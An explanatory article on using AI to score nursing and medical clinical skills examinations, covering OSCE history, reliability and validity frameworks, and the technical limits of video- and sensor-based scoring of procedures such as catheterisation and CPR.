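# Using AI to assess clinical skills in nursing and medical education: reliability and validity

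## Clinical skills examinations and what scoring them by machine involves

Nursing and medical schools need to know whether trainees can carry out practical procedures such as chest compressions, injections and catheter insertion. Usually, a qualified examiner watches the trainee and fills in a form. AI systems can now score a recording of the performance, sometimes using data from sensors in a training manikin, and some also write comments for the trainee.

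Most of these examinations are objective structured clinical examinations (OSCEs), in which trainees move round a circuit of timed stations and all face the same tasks. The format replaced a looser arrangement in which a pair of examiners tested each student on a few patients, so the result depended a good deal on which patients and examiners the student drew. Ronald Harden and colleagues in Dundee and Glasgow published a preliminary report on a structured version in 1975. Their students spent five minutes at each station in a hospital ward, and at some stations an examiner ticked off the student's actions on a list that the panel had agreed beforehand.

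Gleeson (2026), in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*, recalls coining the name later, for a diploma dissertation in Dundee in 1977. The first examination with that name took place that June, when more than 100 final-year students went through 20 surgical stations in one morning. Nursing, radiography and physiotherapy schools have since adopted the format. According to the University of Northampton's *OSCE Nursing* page, the test that nurses trained outside the UK take to join the UK register has ten stations, four of which test practical skills.

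### One station from start to finish

Urinary catheterisation means passing a tube through the urethra into the bladder to drain urine. It is routine on hospital wards, but doing it badly can injure or infect the patient. The station described here combines details from several real ones.

A trainee being examined on urinary catheterization may work on a plastic model of the lower half of a male body, with a reservoir of fluid for the bladder, while an actor sits behind it and plays the patient. *Short- and long-term transfer of urethral catheterization skills from simulation training* (Todsen, Henriksen and colleagues, 2013) describes this arrangement, which was used in Copenhagen so that students would have someone to talk to. The examiner points out the equipment and then starts the clock. Time limits vary. Waters, McVeigh and colleagues (2014) allowed six minutes in *The acquisition and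 retention of urinary catheterisation skills using surgical simulator devices*, while the University of Northampton's *OSCE assessment candidate briefing* (2023) gives about fifteen for each OSCE.

The next steps follow a checklist from a Turkish medical school, which Tekin, Yurdal and colleagues (2025) used to compare human and machine scoring in *Is AI the future of evaluation in medical education?* The trainee introduces herself, explains the procedure and asks for consent. She washes her hands, or tells the examiner that she would, and puts on sterile gloves. She cleans the penis three times with antiseptic gauze, working outward from the opening in widening circles. She lubricates the tip of the catheter, holds the penis in one hand and feeds the catheter in with the other. When the tip reaches the level of the perineum, she lowers the penis so that the tube can follow the bend of the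 urethra. Urine (here, coloured water) runs into the tube. She advances the catheter another two or three centimetres and injects saline to fill a small balloon that holds it in the bladder. Then she draws it back until she feels the balloon catch, and hangs the drainage bag below bladder height. At Northampton, candidates earn no marks for anything they add after the timer reaches zero.

The examiner fills in a form during the procedure and has to judge each step while the trainee is starting the next. The examiner can hear the introduction and see the gauze, but the balloon is inside the manikin, so the examiner infers its position from the urine that appeared before the trainee inflated it. The examiner has to judge sterile technique over the whole procedure, and so must keep watching the gloves. Waters and colleagues, for example, counted the task as complete when urine flowed back and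 the student inflated the balloon safely, with aseptic technique throughout.

### Checklists, global ratings and recordings

Each line on the form is a checklist item, one observable step that the examiner marks as done or not done, or on a short scale. Many forms end with a global rating, a single judgement of the whole performance. Todsen and colleagues used both, with 15 items worth 0 to 4 points each and an overall rating in five categories from poor to excellent.

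A checklist shows the trainee which step went wrong, but *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* points out that a candidate can collect plenty of marks, miss something essential and still pass. On a 60-point form with a single item for sterile handling, a trainee who contaminated the catheter and did everything else perfectly would score 56. The Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC), the UK regulator, guards against this in the marking criteria for its *Test of Competence* (2026). Each station has essential criteria that every candidate must meet, and an examiner can raise a red flag for any action that could harm a patient. A global rating lets the examiner weigh such a lapse directly, but is harder to explain to the trainee. Global ratings may also be more reliable. The review *Assessment formats in dental medicine* rates checklists on their own as the least suitable scoring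 method for reliability, behind global ratings and combinations of the two.

Some marks depend entirely on speech. The NMC criteria label several steps "verbalisation accepted", meaning that the candidate may describe the action instead of doing it. At the suppository station, candidates must say that they would help the patient onto the left side, because health and safety rules forbid moving the manikin. Neither an examiner nor software could mark that station properly from video without sound.

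Examiners often score from video. Todsen and colleagues had raters score the manikin attempts from video and the later attempts on patients in person. Video lets a rater replay a doubtful moment and makes it easier to hide the trainee's identity or level of experience. However, the rater sees only what the camera caught, while an examiner in the room can move for a better view. Many schools already record their stations; Northampton does so for moderation, the checking of examiners' marks. These schools therefore have much of the raw material that scoring software needs, although they collected it for another purpose. In a national survey of trainee advanced practitioners in the UK, respondents raised ethical concerns about video recording without explicit consent (Clarkson, Banks and colleagues, 2026, *Perspectives of advanced practitioner students on reliability and validity*).

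To score such a recording by machine, a school gives the software the recording and the marking form, and the software returns a mark for each step and a total. The software may be a purpose-built system trained on one or a few procedures, or a general multimodal model (one that accepts images, sound or video as well as text) working from the form's wording. Either way, it has to do more than recognise actions, because a step's validity can depend on what happened earlier. *SiMing-Bench* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stitch that looks correct in isolation but is invalid because the trainee picked up the wrong instrument or took the steps out of order. Similarly, at the catheter station, a perfect sweep of the gauze does not count if the glove holding it brushed the bed rail a minute earlier, so the software has to keep track of what the glove has touched.

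### Scores for practice and scores for decisions

The same completed form can serve two purposes. In formative use, the score guides practice. For example, a trainee learns that she forgot to lower the penis and tries again. In summative use, the score determines whether she passes, progresses or joins a professional register.

A wrong mark during practice wastes some effort and may teach a bad habit, but a teacher or a later attempt can correct it. An error in a final examination is more serious because it can let an unsafe nurse qualify or hold back a competent one. Schools that have tried AI scoring have mostly used it where errors do less harm. *Artificial intelligence in undergraduate medical education clinical skills curricula*, a 2026 review of projects since 2022, found that most applications were formative or exploratory, and that every project presented the software as support for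 examiners rather than a replacement.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a score stays the same when something that should not affect it changes, such as the examiner, the day, the choice of station or, for software, the run. Todsen and colleagues tested agreement between examiners. Two urology nurses trained together for 90 minutes, then independently scored videos of 28 students catheterising the manikin. Their scores had an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) of 0.86, which is high.

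That figure only compares two nurses who watched the same attempt, so it doesn't show whether a student would score the same on another day, or whether a student who is good with a catheter is also good at injections. Reliability across tasks depends heavily on the length of the examination. *Assessment formats in dental medicine* gives a reliability of roughly 0.56 for OSCEs with fewer than ten stations and 0.74 for those with more, and Newble (2004), in *Techniques for measuring clinical competence*, identifies the need for long examinations as a particular concern with the format. Better scoring at a single station, by people or machines, can't make up for having too few stations. Cheaper scoring might allow a school to run more of them, which is perhaps the best argument for automation on measurement grounds.

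Validity is the extent to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score, so a score can be valid for one purpose and not for another. For example, a school might take a good mark on a manikin as a sign that the trainee can catheterise a patient. Todsen and colleagues tested something close to this interpretation. After a short course and a test on the manikin, 64 medical students each catheterised a real patient, either one week or six weeks later. The one-week group averaged 46.0 points out of 60 on the manikin and 45.1 on patients, and the six-week group averaged 44.1 and then 46.7. Just over 90% of the students performed acceptably or better on patients.

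This is good evidence that the course prepares students for patients. It is weaker evidence that a student's manikin score predicts how well that student will do with a patient, because group averages can match even when individual students' rankings change. In the one-week group, the spread of scores (the standard deviation) doubled from 5.1 on the manikin to 10.3 on patients, so some students must have done much better or worse with a patient than their manikin scores suggested. The test with patients was also fairly easy, because all of them already lived with a catheter and the researchers excluded anyone with a history of difficult insertions. Since about one student in ten still performed unacceptably, Todsen and colleagues would not recommend letting students work unsupervised after simulation training.

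An AI score can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong. *Can artificial intelligence outperform experts in assessing clinical skills?* (Wang and Wang, 2026) compared the scores that AI systems and pairs of senior clinicians gave the same students at two skills competitions in Nanjing. The software gave identical scores when the researchers reran it on the same data a day later, an ICC of 1.0. Yet for two students taking a patient's history, its marks differed from the clinicians' by 70 and 32 points out of 100. Engineers attributed both gaps to faults in capturing the students' voices, which left the software with incomplete transcripts. Rerunning it on those transcripts would produce the same wrong marks.

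The cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) station is a more arguable case. The software and the clinicians agreed poorly, with an ICC of 0.20 across about a dozen students. In one attempt, the software gave no credit for chest compressions because the student's arms bent too far, while the clinicians gave partial credit for the effort, and their totals differed by 44 points. Reasonable teachers could side with either. A program that gave every student 70 would also be perfectly repeatable, so the software's perfect repeatability doesn't show which score is right.

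### Why schools want machine scoring

OSCEs take a lot of money and staff time. Yokose, Hirosawa and colleagues (2025), in *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students*, cite reports of costs up to €10,000 for one examination and more than €100 per examinee. *Assessment formats in dental medicine* lists about two and a half hours per examinee, which would come to 1,250 hours for a cohort of 500. Wang and Wang say many medical universities in China enrol around that many clinical students a year. Examining them takes about a week and draws clinicians away from several hospitals at once. Nursing and midwifery lecturers in Ethiopia, interviewed for *Implementation of objective structured clinical examination among midwifery and nursing educators*, described large classes and too few trained examiners.

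Recording examinations on video lets evaluators do this work later but doesn't remove it. At the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, evaluators grade students from 15-minute recordings. *Physical Examination Identification in Medical Education Videos* (2025) reports that the physical examination took up an average of 126 seconds in 500 of these recordings. An evaluator who wants to mark only that part must first find it.

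Examiners also lose concentration, which Wang and Wang list among the weaknesses of human scoring. The complaint dates from the early days of the format, when one examiner told Gleeson that working through checklists amounted to "intellectual boredom". Software does not have this problem, however many performances it scores.

The shortage of teachers may matter most when students are practising. Students on the Copenhagen course each had one attempt on the manikin with a teacher's comments before their test. *Practice makes perfect! Patient safety starts in medical school* reports that the Medical University of Vienna teaches basic skills to 660 medical and 80 dental students a year in groups of 10 to 12. That is more than 60 groups. Few schools can afford to have a teacher watch every student repeat a procedure until it is right. A camera and a program might do this at any hour, if the program's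 comments are correct.

Automatic scoring can reduce only some of the costs of an OSCE. Besides examiners, Yokose and colleagues count actors, administrative staff and rooms, which would all still be needed. Automatic scoring may also add costs for cameras, checking the output and hearing appeals.

A school considering such a tool therefore needs to find out three things. The first is whether the tool's scores match those of good examiners, since examiners also make mistakes and agreement with a careless one proves little. The second is how the tool changes feedback. A trainee who practises alone with it may get twenty sets of comments where she used to get one, and will have no easy way of telling which are mistaken. The third is what the school must show before it relies on the scores. This depends on how it will use them, and assessment specialists often work it out with Michael Kane's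 framework, which treats validation as building an argument from the performance to the decision.

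## Stating what the score is for and what must be shown

A company may describe its scoring software as "validated", but according to *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016), this means only that somebody has collected evidence. The evidence may have been unfavourable, or it may have come from trainees quite unlike a school's own.

Cook and Hatala compare educational tests with the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). The test is highly reliable, and raised levels are strongly associated with prostate cancer. But many men without cancer also have raised levels, and screening leads to needless biopsies and worry, so doctors no longer widely recommend the test for screening. They still use the same laboratory test to monitor men already diagnosed with prostate cancer.

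The main reference on this point is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), a US body, has published it since 1966 with the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA), according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. The chapter *Validity* in the 2014 edition treats the phrase "the validity of the test" as a mistake, because the evidence always concerns a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. It requires developers to supply evidence for the uses they intend, and test users to judge that evidence in their own setting. Anyone who puts the scores to a new use has to find the evidence for it. So a school that buys software for practice feedback and later grades students with it can't rely on the company's evidence about practice feedback to justify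 the grades.

### Kane's four inferences

Michael Kane's framework begins with the decision that a school wants to make. The school writes down what it will take the score to mean, what it will do as a result, and what has to be true for that to be reasonable. Kane calls this the interpretation/use argument. The school then gathers evidence, beginning with the assumptions it trusts least, and judges whether the argument holds, which produces the validity argument. Cook, Brydges and colleagues (2015) wrote a practical guide to the framework for medical educators, *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*. They argued that earlier approaches either had too many types of validity or gave no help in deciding which evidence mattered most.

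Without such a plan, researchers tend to collect whatever evidence is easiest to get. Cook and Hatala cite a review of 417 studies of simulation-based assessment, in which 306 compared the scores of experienced and inexperienced people. Of those, 138 offered no other evidence. The comparison proves little, because experienced people differ from beginners in many ways. A program that only timed the procedure would probably rank urology nurses above first-year students without assessing sterile technique. The comparison is more useful when it finds no difference, since a test that can't separate nurses from beginners is almost certainly flawed.

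Kane identifies four inferences that connect a trainee's performance to a decision. One of these, scoring, connects what the trainee did to the mark on the form. If the software marks "lubricates the catheter tip" as done, the school needs evidence that the trainee lubricated it. That evidence might include how teachers worded the item, what recordings the developer used to train the software, and how often careful examiners agree with the software on that step.

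Generalisation is the inference from one mark to the marks the same trainee would earn on other attempts, at other stations or from other scorers. With human examiners, researchers usually check whether a second examiner gives a similar score. If software gives one recording the same score every time, this inference can look safer than it is, because the trainee's next attempt will differ, and the manikin or camera may differ too.

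Extrapolation is the move from the test to work with patients. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* compared AI scores for medical records written by 50 intern doctors with the interns' results on the Mini-CEX, in which a supervisor watches a trainee with a patient and rates the encounter. The correlation was 0.58, so the AI scores accounted for about a third of the variation in the ratings. That is useful evidence, but it falls well short of showing that one score could replace the other. Agreement between software and examiners watching the same manikin is not evidence of extrapolation, although Wang and Wang, who used Kane's framework in Nanjing, classified it as such.

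The last inference, implications, is the move from a belief about the trainee to an action. The school needs to know how the score affects trainees, teachers and patients. In an invented example about lumbar puncture (drawing fluid from around the spinal cord), Cook and Hatala would check whether patients had fewer complications in the year after a school introduced the assessment, and whether trainees sent for extra practice thought the practice worthwhile.

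Strong evidence for one inference does not make up for a gap in another, but a school need not put equal effort into all four. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Kane argues that more ambitious claims need more support. Hodwitz, Rambihar and colleagues applied this to a modest claim in *Using Kane's validity framework to examine the implications of feedback* (2025). They tested 14 cardiology trainees on a heart ultrasound simulator only to give them feedback, so they concentrated on scoring and implications. Two weeks later, they interviewed the trainees about whether the comments were fair and had changed how they worked. For generalisation, they considered agreement between raters enough.

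### Five sources of evidence

Many studies use a different vocabulary, which goes back to the psychologist Samuel Messick. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he treated validity as a single judgement with six aspects. The *Standards* have used a related list of five sources of evidence since 1999.

Evidence about content concerns whether the checklist covers the skill. Evidence about response processes concerns how the trainee produced the performance and how the scorer arrived at the mark. *Validity* gives the example of a judge who should be marking an essay's content but is swayed by the handwriting. A program would make a similar error if it credited handwashing whenever a trainee stood near the sink. Evidence about internal structure concerns how the items relate to each other and to the skill, and it includes most measures of reliability. Evidence about relations to other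 variables comes from comparisons with other measures, such as supervisors' ratings. Evidence about consequences concerns the effects of using the test, whether intended or not.

These sources overlap with Kane's inferences but don't match them one for one. In Cook and Hatala's tables, evidence on response processes mostly supports scoring, evidence on consequences supports implications, and relations to other variables support extrapolation. Content evidence falls under scoring when it concerns the wording of items and under generalisation when it concerns the choice of tasks. Most evidence on internal structure also falls under generalisation. The five sources list kinds of evidence, while Kane's framework helps a school decide what to look for first.

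In *Evaluation of basic life support practice skills based on artificial intelligence technology*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite Messick and raise the hardest question, which is whether their system, built at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai, captures competence or only surface patterns of behaviour. Their evidence was agreement with examiners on total scores, consistency among the items, and a survey of the nurses who took the test. This evidence cannot settle the question, because software that recognised only surface patterns would also agree with examiners as long as competent nurses usually showed those patterns.

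The *Standards* offer limited help with AI. The chapter on technology-based assessment in *Educational Measurement* (2026) notes that the 2014 edition has no section on the subject. A joint committee is revising that edition, and respondents to an NCME survey asked for the new one to cover AI and automation (Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*).

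*Trustworthy AI-Augmented Objective Structured Clinical Examinations in Nursing Education*, a 2026 viewpoint from Taiwan and Japan, says that a validity argument must link the exam's plan and marking form to what scorers observe, and then to the decision based on the score. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026) want evidence that an automated score reflects clinically meaningful competence and holds up across procedures and institutions before it affects progression or certification. For now, they think such scores should be used formatively.

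### One program, two uses

Suppose a nursing school has software that films a trainee catheterising a manikin from two angles, marks 20 steps as done or missed, and writes a comment on each missed step. The school wants students to use it first for practice when no teacher is available. For this use, the school is claiming that the steps marked as missed are the ones the student should work on.

Scoring matters a great deal for this use, because a wrong mark leads to wrong advice. Generalisation matters less, since every attempt gets a fresh score. For extrapolation, it may be enough for ward nurses to confirm that the 20 steps are good practice. The main test is whether students improve. If their software scores rise while an examiner sees no change, they have learned little beyond how to raise the score.

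A year later, the school proposes to use the same software in a final examination. It now claims that a student who passes can catheterise patients safely on a ward. Cook and Hatala consider a similar change of use for their lumbar puncture checklist. They judge the published evidence good enough for deciding whether new doctors may attempt the procedure on a patient under supervision, but insufficient for certifying neurologists to do it alone.

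An error rate that is acceptable for practice can be too high for an examination. Suppose the software wrongly marks a correct step as missed one time in 20. A student who practises a 20-step procedure perfectly will get, on average, one mistaken comment per attempt, which she can check against the video. But if an examination has five essential steps, and a student fails if any of them is marked as missed, about 23 of every 100 students who do everything right would fail (1 − 0.95⁵, assuming the errors are independent). The school could ask an examiner to review every failure, but that would not catch unsafe students who pass because the software overlooks a mistake such as a contaminated glove.

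| Inference and claim | Evidence for practice feedback | Evidence to add for a pass or fail decision | Result that would sink the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: the marks record what the trainee did | Examiners check individual steps on a sample of the school's own recordings | Much stricter: enough recordings of rare, dangerous errors to show how often the software overlooks them | The software credits sterile technique after a glove visibly touches the bed rail |
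| Scoring: only the performance affects the mark | Scores stay the same when staff change the lighting or move the camera | Stricter: similar error rates for trainees with different accents, builds and dominant hands | Dimming the lights lowers the score |
| Generalisation: another attempt would earn a similar score | Recordings of one attempt from two camera positions produce the same comments | Much stricter: attempts on different days and manikins usually give the same pass or fail result | Many trainees pass one day and fail the next |
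| Extrapolation: trainees who score well do well with patients | Ward nurses confirm that the checklist matches good practice | Much stricter: scores predict supervisors' ratings of the same trainees with patients | High scorers do no better with patients than low scorers |
| Implications: using the score does more good than harm | Trainees who use the software later do better in front of an examiner than trainees who practise without it | Stricter, and different in kind: a defensible pass mark, estimates of wrongful passes and failures, and a working appeals process | In practice, scores rise and skill does not; in the examination, unsafe trainees pass |

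The requirements in every row are stricter for pass or fail decisions than for practice, but those for extrapolation probably change most. The matching group averages from Copenhagen would reassure a school using the software for practice. For a pass or fail decision, the school needs to know whether the individuals who did badly on the manikin also did badly with patients.

### What a score leaves out and what it lets in

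A test's construct is the characteristic it should measure. Messick described two main threats to measuring it, and both apply to every assessment. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out an important part of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores.

A camera over a manikin records hands and equipment, but not whether the trainee felt resistance and stopped pushing, or whether she could explain why the patient needed a catheter. Avoiding unnecessary catheters is part of good nursing, yet a student could get full marks for inserting one without considering whether it was needed. The school can narrow its claim to "can carry out the steps" and test judgement elsewhere. It should not report the score as a measure of competence in catheterisation without accounting for what it omits. Human examiners using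 the same checklist would also leave out this judgement, although they might notice a student hesitating and ask why.

Construct-irrelevant variance can make some people's scores too low, which Messick called construct-irrelevant difficulty, or too high, which he called construct-irrelevant easiness. A speech recogniser that works poorly with a student's accent might miss her request for consent, even though a patient would have understood it. A student who knows that the software gives marks for certain phrases might recite them and get credit for checks she never made. Velicki and colleagues list equipment, camera angle, and the surgeon's build and preferred operating style as possible influences on automated surgical scores.

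Whether an influence on the score is irrelevant depends on what the school says it is measuring. If the station tests communication, students should lose marks for mumbling but not for an accent that patients understand. For the same reason, a gap between groups isn't proof of bias. *Validity* looks for the cause of the gap. If students with a particular accent lose marks only on spoken steps, and examiners listening to the recordings hear those steps clearly, the software caused the gap. If the students skipped the steps, the gap reflects their performance.

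Rerunning the software won't expose these problems, so Debelak and Ziegler (2026) propose deliberately changing the input in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*. A few random typing errors should barely change a score for overall writing quality, while many errors or a damaged structure should lower it. They also compare scoring errors across groups. In their trial, the scores were robust, but the gap between human and AI scores varied with the essay topic, which they treat as a sign of unfairness.

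A school could do the same with video. If it darkens a recording or adds background noise, the score should not change. If it films a nurse performing the procedure twice, once correctly and once with a contaminated glove, the performance with the contaminated glove should score lower. Both checks matter, because a program that ignored the gloves would pass the first.

### Whether examiners face the same demands

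An obvious complaint is that schools don't ask this much of examiners. A nurse lecturer may mark final examinations after a short briefing, and nobody asks for evidence that her marks predict how students treat patients. Kinnear, Schumacher and colleagues (2022), in *How argumentation theory can inform assessment validity*, found that supposed validity arguments in health professions education are often just clusters of evidence, with no framework for weighing it. Center for Assessment's *Beyond Faster and Cheaper, Could Automated Scoring Produce Better Scores* adds that critics fault machines for not scoring as people do, when nobody fully understands how people score. (The Center is a US non-profit organisation that advises on testing.)

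The complaint is right about current practice, which is a reason to examine the examiners more closely but a poor reason to relax the demands on software. Every claim in the table applies equally to human examiners, who can also respond to an accent or overlook a contaminated glove. If examiners miss four contaminated gloves in ten and the software misses two, the school should know that before rejecting the software as imperfect.

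The evidence needed for software still has to differ in places from that needed for human examiners, because they make different errors. Different examiners usually mark different stations, so one lecturer's dislike of a left-handed technique affects only a few marks. A single program scoring every station could penalise every left-handed student in the school every year. Evidence about software may also transfer less well to new tasks. Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* notes that a machine trained to score one item often does poorly on others. A general multimodal model that works from the wording of the form may adapt better, but a school would still have to check.

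Software is easier to test than a human examiner in one respect. A school can run 500 recordings through it overnight, then change the lighting and run them again, which would be impractical with a human examiner. Center for Assessment suggests that machines might also help identify which features human scorers respond to, which would strengthen the case for both human and machine scores.

The fair comparison for an AI program is whatever the school would otherwise do. For a student practising alone, the alternative may be no feedback, so a program with known faults could still be worth having. In a final examination, the alternative is usually a trained examiner, and the school could instead spend the money on training examiners better. The chapter *Validity* gives the example of schools that use computers to grade essays more consistently, and so lose the educational benefits of training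 teachers to grade more consistently themselves.

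## How a recording becomes a score

A school needs to know roughly how a recording becomes a mark to judge whether the mark accurately reflects what the trainee did, because each stage can lose information that the mark depends on. A purpose-built system measures specific features of the recording, such as the position of a wrist, and applies rules or a trained classifier to the measurements. A multimodal model receives still frames from the video, a transcript of the speech and the text of the marking form, and returns a score and a reason for each item. Some systems combine the two approaches.

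### Measuring a performance with purpose-built software

Chest compressions suit this design because guidelines specify a rate of 100 to 120 a minute and a depth of 5 to 6 cm. In *EgoEMS*, Weerasinghe, Ge and colleagues (2025) describe a system built at the University of Virginia that estimates both, as a step towards software that assists ambulance crews. They recorded 62 people, 46 of them emergency medical staff, in 233 simulated emergencies. Each responder wore a chest camera and a smartwatch. In the cardiac arrest trials, a distance sensor in the manikin measured the true depth of each compression.

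The video part of the system analyses the recording in five-second windows. One program finds the most prominent hand in each frame and draws a box round it. A second locates the joints inside the box to get the wrist's position. The system smooths the wrist's path to remove jitter, then counts the peaks in its up-and-down movement. Nine peaks in five seconds make 108 compressions a minute. Simple rules turn this rate into advice: "Go faster" below 100, "Go slower" above 120, and "Doing great" in between. Three similar rules cover depth.

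One missed peak lowers the estimated rate by 12 compressions a minute, which is more than half the width of the recommended range. When two responders worked together, the software often followed the wrong person's wrist. It also lost the wrist when something blocked the view or when the wearer turned to a colleague, moving the camera. The root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 28.6 compressions a minute from video and 14.9 from the smartwatch, whose motion sensor doesn't need a clear view. The advice on rate was right 52% of the time from video and 64% from the watch. A fixed camera filming one trainee would avoid some of these faults, but the trainee's hands could still be hidden from view.

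Most checklist items are actions rather than numbers, so the software has to recognise them. Weerasinghe and colleagues labelled 67 steps by hand, such as checking for a pulse or attaching defibrillator pads, and trained classifiers on the labelled examples. When each clip contained a single step, the best classifier identified it correctly 62.3% of the time. Qwen-2.5, a general model not trained on these recordings, was correct 38.3% of the time. Identifying a step doesn't establish that it was done well, since a trainee can attach the pads in the wrong place.

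### Why one camera misjudges depth

The same wrist movement covers less of the picture when it happens further from the camera, so the software needs to know the distance to convert the movement to centimetres. If it assumes that the trainee is 2 m from the camera but she has set up the manikin at 2.2 m, it measures her correct 5 cm chest compression as about 4.5 cm and prompts her to press deeper. The camera angle also matters, because hands filmed from directly overhead move away from the camera and barely shift in the picture. On a soft mattress, the whole manikin sinks, so the wrist travels further than the chest compresses.

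Weerasinghe and colleagues tried two ways of estimating compression depth from video. The first multiplied the movement in the picture by a constant tuned by trial and error, and its typical error was 26 mm. The second used a model that estimates distances from a single image, scaled with an object at a known distance, and its error was 32 mm. The target range, 5 to 6 cm, is only 10 mm wide. The smartwatch's error was 12 mm, and adding video barely reduced it. Even so, depth advice based on the tuned constant was right 70% of the time. One possible reason is that a 3 cm compression misread as 1 cm still produces the correct advice to press deeper.

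Sensors in contact with the chest or hands avoid much of this. *A Closed-Loop CPR Training Glove with Integrated Tactile Sensing and Haptic Feedback* (2026) describes a glove that estimates compression rate, compression force and hand position. The researchers also used the glove to check for pressure that leans to one side and for fingers lifting, which a camera would struggle to see with one hand on top of the other. Reaching the recommended depth on an adult man's chest typically takes 500 to 600 newtons, but force only approximates depth because some chests are stiffer than others. If a school's manikin already measures depth, there is little reason to estimate it from video.

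### Giving a general model the recording

A multimodal model needs no separate program for each measurement. Software selects frames from the video, and a speech recogniser transcribes the speech, though some models take the audio directly. The model receives these along with the marking form, and it can use only the frames that the software selected.

Google's Gemini models receive one frame of video a second by default, according to Google's developer guide *Video understanding*, which is too few to count chest compressions. Counting a repeated movement takes more than two frames per cycle. Compressions at 100 to 120 a minute are 1.67 to 2 cycles a second, so the software needs more than 3.3 frames a second at the slower rate and more than 4 at the faster one.

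Below that rate, the frames can be badly misleading. At one frame a second and 120 compressions a minute, the hands complete two full cycles between frames, so every frame shows them at the same height and the trainee appears to be kneeling still. At 110 compressions a minute, each frame shows the hands a little earlier in the cycle, and the sequence looks like one slow compression every six seconds. At 130 a minute, which is too fast, it also looks like one every six seconds. Two frames a second would be just as misleading. A model might still return a sensible-looking compression rate, perhaps because the trainee counted aloud or because 110 is a common answer, so a school should check any rate against the manikin's reading.

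Sampling only some of a video's frames affects slower procedures less, but it can still miss brief mistakes. If a sterile glove brushes the bed rail for 0.3 seconds, a system that samples one frame a second has about a 30% chance of capturing the contact.

*VideoACE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on fast actions from sport, fighting and dance. At one frame a second, five models answered 37% to 45% of the counting questions correctly, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. When the models could request particular moments at up to 24 frames a second, two Gemini models rose to about 75%, although the closer inspection cost roughly five times as much across the whole test. Qwen3.7-Flash gained less than four points on counting, and in more than half of the question groups it gave its final answers without a second round of inspection.

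Google now sells something similar, an "agentic" mode that launched on 1 September 2026, according to the technology site tbreak (2026). The model chooses which parts of a video to inspect and at what frame rate, but the default is still one frame a second. Two schools could therefore get different marks from the same model and recording because one had changed a setting.

Sending a model every frame of a recording can reduce its accuracy. In *TimeBlind* (2026), a test of how well models follow events in time, accuracy peaked at 5 frames a second and fell at 10. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports the same peak for older models and a sharp decline at 15 to 25 frames a second, which it attributes to redundant frames exceeding what the model can take in.

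### Finding an examination and judging it

In *Zero-Shot Multimodal Question Answering for Assessment of Medical Student OSCE Physical Exam* (2024), Holcomb, Kang and colleagues at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center turned 191 recordings of one OSCE station into text. Students at the station were supposed to examine the patient's mouth, ears and nose. Speech recognition software transcribed the audio, and other software tracked the student's hands and picked frames in which a hand was near the patient's ear. A multimodal model then described the posture, tools and hand movements in each frame. The researchers put the transcript and descriptions in time order to make an "exam story", then asked a language model questions such as whether the student had examined the nose.

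Four recordings were used to develop the method and the other 187 to test it. Its answers matched those of trained evaluators between 26% and 83% of the time, depending on the model and the input. A program that always answered yes would also have matched the evaluators about 83% of the time, because students had properly performed the mouth, ear and nose examinations 94%, 75% and 81% of the time.

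The transcript alone generally worked better than the frames alone or the two combined, because students tend to announce what they are about to do. Whenever a phrase such as "take a look at your ear" appeared in the transcript, the evaluators had given credit for that examination. Holcomb and colleagues point out that the phrase does not show how well the student did it. The transcript would be the same whether the student held the otoscope correctly or badly.

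When working from video frames, the models rarely identified the instrument in the nose examination, and they misplaced hands, probably in part because the camera filmed over the student's shoulder. When a model's answer came back in the wrong format, the software recorded it as a no, a marking decision few teachers would endorse. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2024, but they still can't see what the student's body blocks from the camera, and a student announcing a step still isn't evidence of technique.

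The second study, *Physical Examination Identification in Medical Education Videos*, had the easier task of finding when a physical examination was under way in each 15-minute recording. Software took one frame a second from 500 recordings, set aside the frames with no people in them and cropped the rest. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of six models for labelling frames, then chose one of five descriptions for each frame. Single frames were hard to interpret. GPT-4o correctly labelled only 63.5% of the frames from real examinations and mislabelled most of the rest as conversation.

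The researchers corrected the labels with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that assumes a true sequence of activities behind a noisy series of observations. From 50 of the recordings, they estimated how often students switch from one activity to another from one second to the next, and how often GPT-4o mistakes one activity for another. An algorithm then found the most probable true sequence for each recording. If 30 seconds of "examination" contain two seconds of "conversation", the algorithm will usually treat the whole stretch as examination, because students seldom stop and restart so quickly.

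With this correction, the system captured 99.8% of examination time. About a fifth of the footage it selected showed something else, but an evaluator would still need to watch only 175 seconds instead of 900. Some errors came from the camera's view. The system missed an examination around a patient's legs because they were out of shot, and another because the student blocked the view of the patient's hands. A walking test looked like a patient crossing the room because the student only gave spoken instructions. The system also mistook a student lowering the patient's chair for one examining the shoulders. The researchers recommend placing the camera at eye level, to the side, with both people in view.

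The 99.8% shows that the system rarely misses an examination, but the study did not test whether it could mark one. The human labels recorded only when examinations began and ended, so a student who listened to the lungs in the wrong places would get the same label, "performing a physical examination", as one who listened in the right places. The correction could even make marking harder, because a method that smooths out a stray second may also smooth out a one-second mistake. For now, such a system is best used to take a human examiner straight to the relevant part of the recording.

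### When trainees talk and when they don't

Speech was also useful in nursing. Choi, Finch and colleagues at Emory University used 50 recordings of qualified nurses in further training, each carrying out a head-to-toe physical assessment, to train models to divide the recordings into segments and recognise 15 skills. A language model clearly outperformed two vision models, although all three confused similar skills. The researchers conclude that what students say is crucial to assessing them, and recommend combining speech with video.

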